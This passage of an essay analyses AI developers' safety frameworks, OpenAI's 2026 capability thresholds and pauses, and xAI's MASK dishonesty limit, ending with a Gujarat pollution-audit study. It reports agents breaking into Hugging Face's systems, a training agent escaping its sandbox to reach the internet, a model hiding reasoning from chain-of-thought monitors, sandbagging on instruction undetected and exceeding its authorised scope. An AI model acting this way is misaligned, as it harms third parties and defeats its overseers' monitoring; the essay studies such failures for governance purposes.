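| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

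Before releasing a model that is High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have security controls and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that is High in self-improvement needs only the security controls. For a Critical model, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

The framework also instructs OpenAI to halt, but only until it has *specified* safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it could end the halt by finishing a document, or avoid the halt by finishing the document before a model becomes Critical. It would still have to protect the model during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had no such standard and expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The LessWrong critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed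 out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, when Astra may have reached the Critical level, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The 2025 version also removed persuasion as a category. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed other remedies, such as rules on political use. That may be right, but no test of persuasion can now trigger any action under this framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does set risk tiers for manipulation.

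### Who decides

OpenAI's evaluators begin with automated tests, for which the company has chosen in advance the scores that suggest a model has crossed a threshold. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best scaffolding available, and treat the result as a lower bound on the capability users might get from it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. The group also weighs how sound the tests were, so a high score alone doesn't determine its decision.

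The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can decide without consulting them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. So the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold were appointed by the person whose product they would delay, and they are supposed to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Because someone has to make a new decision at nearly every stage, only the Critical halt comes close to an automatic pause.

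OpenAI also has a competitor clause, which allows it to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

A less conspicuous passage allows rivals' behaviour to affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Williams and Freund's worry about Anthropic's escape clause applies here too, since a developer can always argue that its own model adds little risk.

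### Testing time and the evaluation reports

The framework came out shortly after press reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted. People familiar with the testing told the *Financial Times* that staff and outside testers now got days for work that used to take months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI responded that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it was confident in its methods.

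These mostly anonymous accounts describe ordinary commercial haste. Nobody in them claims that OpenAI cut testing short to avoid a threshold. OpenAI's own explanation is at least consistent with the framework, which calls for automated tests because the company now releases models more often, and for occasional deeper studies to check those tests. But a good team may demonstrate a dangerous ability in an afternoon, while credibly ruling one out takes many failed attempts, so testers with less time will more often report that they found nothing.

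In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported that their models did well on dangerous-capability tests and then concluded that the models were safe, usually without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. One of his examples was OpenAI's o3, which matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests in its report. OpenAI still placed it below High and did not state what result would have placed it at that level. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' tests drew out too little of what their models could do, and that outsiders had too little information to tell how much this mattered.

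OpenAI may have reasoned more carefully than its report shows, and a developer has good reason to keep details of biological weapons tests private. It could still publish which test result would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI had promised in the framework to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, so Stein-Perlman was asking for something close to what it had already offered.

### High as a precaution

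Soon afterwards OpenAI stopped trying to keep its models below High in biology. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and other tools on a user's behalf, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but could not rule it out. In February 2026 it used the same reasoning for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, which became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Both decisions were precautionary activations, like Anthropic's in May 2025.

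In both cases OpenAI had time to prepare. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI set out its plans for biological safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the threshold. The label required OpenAI to have security controls and protections against misuse before release. OpenAI was already building these, so applying the label added relatively little burden.

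GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute over what else the label required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that a High cybersecurity rating called for, and that this broke a California law requiring developers to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that had both strong cyber ability and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

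The wording partly supports both sides. OpenAI's safeguards for a High cyber model include protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy, which favours The Midas Project. But the neighbouring column, on risks, describes a model that also has long-range autonomy and could get past OpenAI's monitoring, and the safeguard may well have been meant for that case. The same requirement appeared with the word "probably" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in 2025, so the doubt predates the dispute.

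The Midas Project's reading fits the rule's wording more naturally. OpenAI's reading also makes the duty depend on a further judgement by the company's own evaluators, about an ability that the framework lists under "Research Categories", outside the three areas it formally tracks. The dispute was over what the High label required, and nobody contested the label. Similarly, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard, which changed what ASL-3 required but not the model's level.

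### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

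Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. The framework did require stronger safeguards, because that rule also covers models that OpenAI *forecasts* will become Critical. But it requires OpenAI to halt all further development only when a model has reached that level, and OpenAI had not declared that Astra had. Saying that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level let OpenAI take a middle course between continuing as before and stopping.

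OpenAI made the declaration twenty-five days later, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user administrator privileges.

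OpenAI declared that the threshold had been crossed, though a reluctant evaluator could have argued that it hadn't. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, while the published examples cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's decision counts against the claim that developers always interpret their tests in their own favour.

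However, OpenAI declared the crossing when it had the least to lose by doing so, as the toy model predicts. In the same post, it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had done the most demanding work while the model's status was still uncertain, and the halt in its written policy never delayed a model that it had called Critical. A Critical label also advertises how capable a model is, which may make it easier to apply. These incentives don't mean that the finding was wrong.

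The evidence for the safeguards was weaker. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set traps modelled on a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With production safeguards off, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh the result alongside signs that the model can tell when it is being tested.

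OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also reports a setback. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Astra put less incriminating material there than Sol had, and when OpenAI told it to underperform on tests deliberately, the monitors did not detect it. These were artificial conditions, and in other tests Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol. Still, Astra's release depended on a finding that its safeguards were sufficient. Such a finding rests on failures not having occurred, which makes it easier to dispute than a working exploit.

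OpenAI limited the release as well. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a few organisations got the model on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. Only a few testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded this restriction would block some legitimate defensive work.

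### The stops of August and September

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its strongest models several times that summer. It made each judgement itself, mostly without comparing a score with a threshold.

| What stopped | What set it off | Who judged | Did a written rule compel it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra work without the new security controls, from 7 August | Test results | OpenAI, with expert assessments | Largely: the framework requires safeguards during development | Work resumed as it met the controls; Astra released on 3 September |
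| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; disclosed 18 August | The Hugging Face incident, plus early evidence on Astra | OpenAI | No | Smaller-scale training resumed under stricter controls |
| The largest planned training run | The same | OpenAI | No | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models, from 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet | OpenAI | No | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
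| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope | OpenAI | Possibly, if the model was also Critical | OpenAI shelved the planned release |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August training stops. The Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra had convinced OpenAI that models could be dangerous before release. It had not been monitoring all the training and testing in which models used tools, so it extended the monitoring. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. It admitted to "great cost and delays".

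No rule required OpenAI to pause, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the decision as a judgement. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were outrunning safety. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest report, so OpenAI was the more cautious of the two that week.

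The September stop followed more directly from an event. An agent being trained in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet used a configuration error to get out and contact another company's chatbot. This happened only 23 days after OpenAI had judged its new security good enough to restart its largest run. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. A few services still had outside connections, for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI's judgement in August that its defences were ready had been too optimistic.

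The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also reports the company's more reassuring finding that no route to the internet was trivial to exploit while hiding from its monitors. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told the two groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. In November, OpenAI let METR and three other groups begin assessments inside the company.

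An incident is harder to explain away than a test score. A team can rerun a disappointing test or question its design, but Hugging Face would have known about the break-in whatever OpenAI concluded. In the toy model's terms, the chance of discovery was close to one. People can still disagree about what an incident means. OpenAI tested its production safeguards afterwards and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in, which happened because the agents were running without them. That conclusion is plausible, and it also places the fault in the test environment rather than in OpenAI's products.

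Many incidents are discovered only if somebody looks for them. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A developer that reviewed its logs less carefully would have had fewer incidents to report and fewer occasions to stop. Waiting for incidents also means that a developer stops only after something has gone wrong, which often harms another company.

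The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is an exception to this pattern. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No clear rule forced OpenAI to do this, which makes the decision the best evidence from 2026 that unwelcome test results can lead a company to give up a planned product. But the decision came during the training pause, when OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny and releasing such a model would have been especially embarrassing, so it's hard to know whether the same results would have stopped the release under less scrutiny.

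On 30 November OpenAI said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and proposed that AI developers agree on capability thresholds that none of them would cross without showing that its safeguards were sufficient. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity leaves less doubt than a test of attack skills about whether evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, though someone still has to choose the text and run the measurement. The criteria for crossing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI said in September that Astra was already harder to monitor than the model before it.

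## A published score as the condition for release: xAI's dishonesty limit

Anthropic and OpenAI describe most of their thresholds in words. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, instead wrote two numbers into its safety policy. One made a model's release depend on how often it lies in MASK, a public test. Checking a score against a numerical limit, such as 49% against 50%, takes no interpretation. In March of that year, METR (2025) had noted that xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while most other developers did not.

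### The rule and its exception

In February, xAI (2025) published a draft policy that covered only models it was not yet developing. The company promised a new version within three months but took six. The new version, the Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025), set the criterion for deploying a system as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". It also required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a set on biological and chemical weapons, which xAI had written with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

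Taken alone, the MASK sentence means that xAI should not release a model that scores 50% or more. But the framework sets no consequence for a breach, so a breach does not compel a pause. xAI also allows that the expected benefits of some releases may "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", and gives the example of a model with dangerous cyber skills that goes only to trusted defenders. Someone at xAI therefore still has to decide whether to release a model that breaches the limit, and the limit doesn't apply to development.

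In December 2025, xAI renamed the document but kept both the MASK limit and the exception word for word (xAI, 2025). The latest version, in force since 30 June 2026, has no numerical limit and does not mention MASK. xAI (2026) now promises to develop or release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, based on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". If the risks are too high, it may restrict who can use the model or assess it again. As written, this is stricter than the old rule because it covers development and drops the passage about benefits. However, outsiders can no longer check the company's judgment against a published score.

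### What MASK measures

MASK tests whether a model will knowingly contradict its own beliefs under pressure. According to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, it concentrates on situations where honesty matters, such as professional communication and the reporting of statistics. Each item is built around a simple proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. This example comes from Scale AI, which keeps a private set of 500 items.

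Evaluators put the model in a situation where a lie would be useful, such as writing publicity for a politician who claims that the rate was lower. In a separate conversation without that pressure, they ask the model what it believes, then compare the two answers. A model that repeats a false figure it believes has made a mistake but has not lied.

In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it:

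$$\text{dishonesty rate} = \frac{\text{questions with a consistent belief that the model contradicts}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A model can therefore lower its dishonesty rate without telling the truth more often, by evading questions or giving inconsistent answers about what it believes. Suppose a model has a consistent belief on 800 of 1,000 questions and contradicts it on 440. Its rate across all 1,000 questions is 44%, which is under the limit. If evaluators counted only the 800 questions on which it could have lied, the rate would be 55%, which is over the limit. These figures are invented. xAI does not publish the breakdown readers would need to calculate the second rate for Grok.

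The LessWrong critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That seems too strong, because people supervise a model partly by asking it what it is doing, which is harder if the model lies when a lie is useful. But xAI's own explanations of its scores partly support the objection. xAI suggested that one model's high dishonesty rate came partly from training it to answer every request that showed no clear criminal intent, and that another's low rate came from better instruction-following. If so, the score depends a good deal on how obedient a model is.

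### The published rates

| Model | Date of card | Test conditions | Rate | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | System prompt tells it to be honest | 43% | 7 points below |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | System prompt restates the safety policy; no coding tools | 71.9% | 21.9 above |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 19 September 2025 | No honesty instruction | 47% | 3 below |
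| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 19 September 2025 | No honesty instruction | 63% | 13 above |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 19 September 2025 | Honesty instruction added | 21% | 29 below |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 19 September 2025 | Honesty instruction added | 54% | 4 above |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 17 November 2025 | Production system prompt; honesty training | 49% | 1 below |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 17 November 2025 | Production system prompt; honesty training | 46% | 4 below |
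| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | Modified version of MASK | 27% | 23 below |

xAI exceeded its limit within a week of publishing it. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company reported a rate of 71.9% and released the model anyway. It argued that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns", because the model was for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. Yet the same card warns that it "can be used as a general-purpose chat model", which was xAI's reason for running most of its usual safety tests. The card does not mention the limit. A breach cost xAI almost nothing, and in the toy model an evaluator in that position has no reason to hide one.

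The results for Grok 4 Fast also suggest that the limit put little pressure on anyone. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), adding a few sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, cut the model's dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% when it reasoned before answering. A company determined to look good on MASK would have added those sentences to the deployed prompt. xAI left them out, although another passage in the card implies that it had included them. It advised developers who needed a truthful model to add them and turn reasoning on. Without reasoning, the model exceeded the limit with or without the added sentences.

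Grok 4.1 with reasoning came closest to the 50% limit, scoring 49%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives no margin of error for that score and no number of runs. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of such situations, the margin is about 3 points either way, so the true rate could easily be above 50%. With a score this close, rerunning the test and keeping the favourable result could decide the outcome. In its rankings, Scale AI counts one model as better than another only if their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. If xAI had required the whole interval to lie below 50%, Grok 4 would have passed at 43% and Grok 4.1 with reasoning would have failed.

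The next score is hard to compare with the others. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a "modified version" of MASK without describing the modification. It compares this with Grok 4's 43% but omits Grok 4.1's 49%. xAI did not score the mode in which Grok 4.20 runs as several cooperating agents, because MASK has to override the system prompts that the agents depend on.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) use yet another version, MASK-Rectified, and xAI corrected the Grok 4.6 result five days after first publishing the card. The company had dropped the limit by then, so neither release depended on the score.

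Four of the rates in the table are within 10 points below the limit. Only one is within 10 points above it, and it comes from a test with a prompt that xAI did not deploy. This looks like *bunching*, an excess of reported results just on the favourable side of a threshold, but it could also be chance. If a rate near the limit were equally likely to land on either side, at least four out of five would fall below it about one time in five. Without the undeployed prompt, all four of the remaining rates near the limit are below it, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The strength of the pattern therefore depends on whether that prompt is counted.

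Even one in 16 overstates the evidence, because two of the four rates belong to the same model and all four come from one company that reuses its training methods. Nobody knows what the rates would have been without a limit. A developer that honestly trained its models until they passed would also produce scores just below the limit. Showing that scores bunch there takes many readings and preferably independent repeats of the same measurements, which researchers had for pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

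### Who chose 50%

xAI chose the benchmark, the level and the test conditions, and its framework gives no reason for 50%. The company dated the framework and the Grok 4 card the same day, so it very probably knew that its best model was already under the limit. Grok 4's 43% also depended on an honesty instruction. xAI reported that such instructions lower deception sharply, but did not publish the rate without one, which may have been above 50%.

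One advantage of xAI's limit is that current models can meet it. An unattainable honesty score would have put xAI's evaluators under the same pressure that Anthropic's higher thresholds put on its staff. *The MASK Benchmark* also offers 1,000 public scenarios that anyone with access to a model can run, so outsiders are more likely to discover a false report. But a developer can train on public questions, so a private set like Scale AI's would be a safer basis for a rule.

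The bigger gap in xAI's rule is that it doesn't specify the test conditions. On the published figures, Grok 4 Fast passes with reasoning and fails without it, and the framework doesn't specify which result counts. The biology limit has a similar problem. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of plainly worded requests for restricted biology information, but 20% of those that included text designed to get past it. The limit of 5% lies between those figures. The model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter, but xAI did not say whether the limit applied to plain requests or to attacks.

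### Numbers that start more testing

Under Magic's 2024 policy, by contrast, a high enough score on a coding benchmark would lead the company to begin testing for dangerous capabilities. Crossing this threshold creates work for the evaluators but doesn't in itself delay a product. A company that sells coding models also wants to report the highest coding score it can, so it has less reason to understate the result. But coding skill is only an indirect guide to other dangers, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

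Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced, sets alert thresholds below the level of capability that the company considers critical. Reaching an alert threshold is a warning, so evaluators can report it without declaring that the model is dangerous. They still have to judge later whether the model has reached the critical level, and finding that it has would have consequences as serious as without the alert. But the alert gives the developer time to build safeguards first.

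How much time it buys depends on the gap between the lines. Suppose a model's score rises by $g$ points a month, evaluators test every $m$ months, and safeguards take $t$ months to build. In the worst case the model passes the alert threshold just after a test, so the gap has to be at least

$$g(m + t).$$

For example, if scores rise 3 points a month, tests run every three months and building takes four months, the gap must be 21 points. These values are invented. A developer that wants fewer alerts can choose a narrower gap, and outsiders will struggle to show that it is too narrow unless they know how fast scores are rising.

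Numerical thresholds also become outdated quickly. xAI's 2025 framework includes WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On its biology questions, human experts scored 61%, Grok 4 scored 87% and Grok 4.20 scored 91%. A threshold at the human level would have been out of date when xAI published the framework, and scores so close to the maximum are a poor measure of how much more dangerous the next model is.

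Developers have to replace tests like these, and each time they choose a new test and a new threshold. They could make the change easier to check by running the old and new tests on the same model and publishing both scores. If xAI had done this with Grok 4.20, readers could tell how much of the fall from 49% to 27% came from a more honest model and how much from the modified test.

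## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on honest reporting

A handful of scores from one company is too few to show whether a limit distorted them. Between 2009 and 2011, four economists collected enough measurements to answer that question for industrial pollution in Gujarat, a state in western India. Auditors there were reporting that plants were just within the legal limits when many were well above them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that most of the false reports disappeared at the plants where they changed how auditors were selected and paid, about half of the total, chosen at random.

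### Auditors whom the plants chose and paid

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit system in 1996 because inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, were not working. Every year each highly polluting plant had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Board. If the report showed a breach, the Board could fine the plant or close it. In the year before the experiment, the Board cut off water or electricity at least once to about one in ten of the plants.

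The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But the plant chose the auditor and could make payment depend on the report's contents, so auditors known for leniency got more work.

Low prices suggest that some audits involved little work. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time, and plants in the study paid 24,000 on average. Taking the required samples and having a laboratory analyse them cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The Board thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, complaining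 that the Board never followed up on them.

### The four changes

The study covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. The old rules continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers and the Board changed the rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
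2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of an average audit and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate they were.

The repeat measurements, called *back-checks*, are independent checks for false or careless reports. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, with the same technology, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would repeat. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

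To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading $b_p$ for each pollutant $p$ from the auditor's reading $a_p$, and divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of the back-checks:

$$\Delta_p = \frac{a_p - b_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000. A weakness of the formula is that an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still score well, although overstating a pollutant would not have helped the plant.

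In the toy model's rule, $p > D/(qF)$, assignment and central payment lower $D$, back-checks raise $q$, and accuracy pay raises $F$.

### Bunching below the limit

The clearest evidence concerns particulates, the small particles in chimney gases, which were limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors or giving the Board the results. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did.

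The auditors had placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found 19% there. This difference is evidence of false reporting. If plants had spent just enough on filters to get under the limit, or the Board had set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet, the true readings would have bunched there too.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. No plant would pay an auditor to make it look dirtier than it was. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors reported a figure just under the limit by default because this was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

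Plants knew the date of an audit in advance but not that of a back-check, so some of the gap could have come from plants running their pollution controls for the auditor and switching them off afterwards. That would not explain why audits cost less than the measurements in them, or why there was an improvement under the new rules, when plants also knew the audit dates.

Duflo and colleagues compared audits with back-checks under both sets of rules. The last three rows of the table cover eight air and water pollutants together.

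| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checked particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits, compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
| Extra readings at 75–100% of the limit in audits, compared with back-checks | 27 points | 9 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

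False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, though some bunching remained.

Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Across both years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The difference therefore did not arise simply because better auditors had moved to the reformed plants.

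### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants still audited under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. They argue against capping because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also far above average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

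The share of readings within the limits rose only from about 57% to 60%, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, which fits how the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant over a limit but below 1.5 times that limit, and in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Plants evidently responded to the level at which serious penalties became likely, while auditors under the old rules had bunched their readings at the legal limit, where penalties were usually mild.

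Breaching the limit had no automatic consequence, because officials decided each time how to respond. The bunching suggests that evaluators may shade their results even under these conditions, if the client prefers a clean report and chooses who writes it.

Some plants avoided the threshold by not filing an audit. About 30% failed to file in a typical year, and the new rules did not significantly change that. Pollution also fell less among the plants that did file, which Duflo and colleagues take as a sign that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were not filing. AI evaluations can have the same gap, because even an honest evaluator can't report a dangerous capability that nobody tests for.

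### Which change did the work?

The experiment does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor paid from a central pool would benefit from being known as lenient. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee without doing the work.

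Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year later than the rest. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been drifting down during 2009, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. At the start of 2010, when accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The timing suggests that the pay made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so anything else that changed at the reformed plants that January could have contributed. The new rules had already raised reported pollution in the first year, before accuracy affected pay.

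The evidence for back-checks is weaker. When the colleges began checking plants under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a client checked reported more accurately at other plants under those rules, presumably because they realised those plants could be checked too.

Copying only one part of the reform for AI may therefore not produce the full effect. Paying evaluators from a central fund would copy only one of the four changes, and the Gujarat results do not show how much that change would achieve on its own.

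### What the Board's inspectors knew

The same four economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, and its result is a reason not to take all choice away from evaluators. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied inspections by the Board's own staff. They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the Board to choose the extra inspections at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

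The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the Board chose itself. When the Board used its own judgement, it visited half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Using a simulation based on their model, the economists estimated that an inspection the Board targeted cut pollution three times more than a random one. The simulation assumes that the Board targets plants to cut pollution as much as it can, so the estimate would not hold for a regulator that chose its targets for worse reasons.

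In their *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) rule out one other reason for the weak result. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were getting the extra inspections, and they treated similar readings alike. The supplement also follows one plant through the Board's procedure. Inspectors visited in September 2008, and the Board ordered the plant to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but after two more inspections the Board ordered it closed again in May. The Board lifted the order in June, after the plant had changed its production process. The plant had to meet conditions before it could restart, and officials had to judge at every stage whether it had done enough.

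The two experiments are compatible. In the audits, plants had chosen their own auditors and gained from false reports, so taking that choice away made the reports more honest. The Board, which chose where to inspect, wanted to find violators and had some idea where they were, though its information was still poor according to the 2018 study. An AI regulator could draw evaluators at random from a qualified pool to make their reports more honest. But if it also picked the capabilities to test at random, or held evaluators to a fixed list, it would waste what they knew about where the danger was likely to be.

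### What became of the reform

The Board changed its audit rules in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that someone must double-check the auditors' work, and describes the changes as part of what the experiment had tested. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, auditors were also to receive a predetermined fee. All four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network, and 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, helped to pay for the study, so these accounts come from people with a stake in its success. They are good evidence that the Board adopted the rules, but the effects may not have lasted.

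The 2013 study had warned that the effects might fade, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. It tentatively estimated the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though the estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### From smokestacks to AI capabilities

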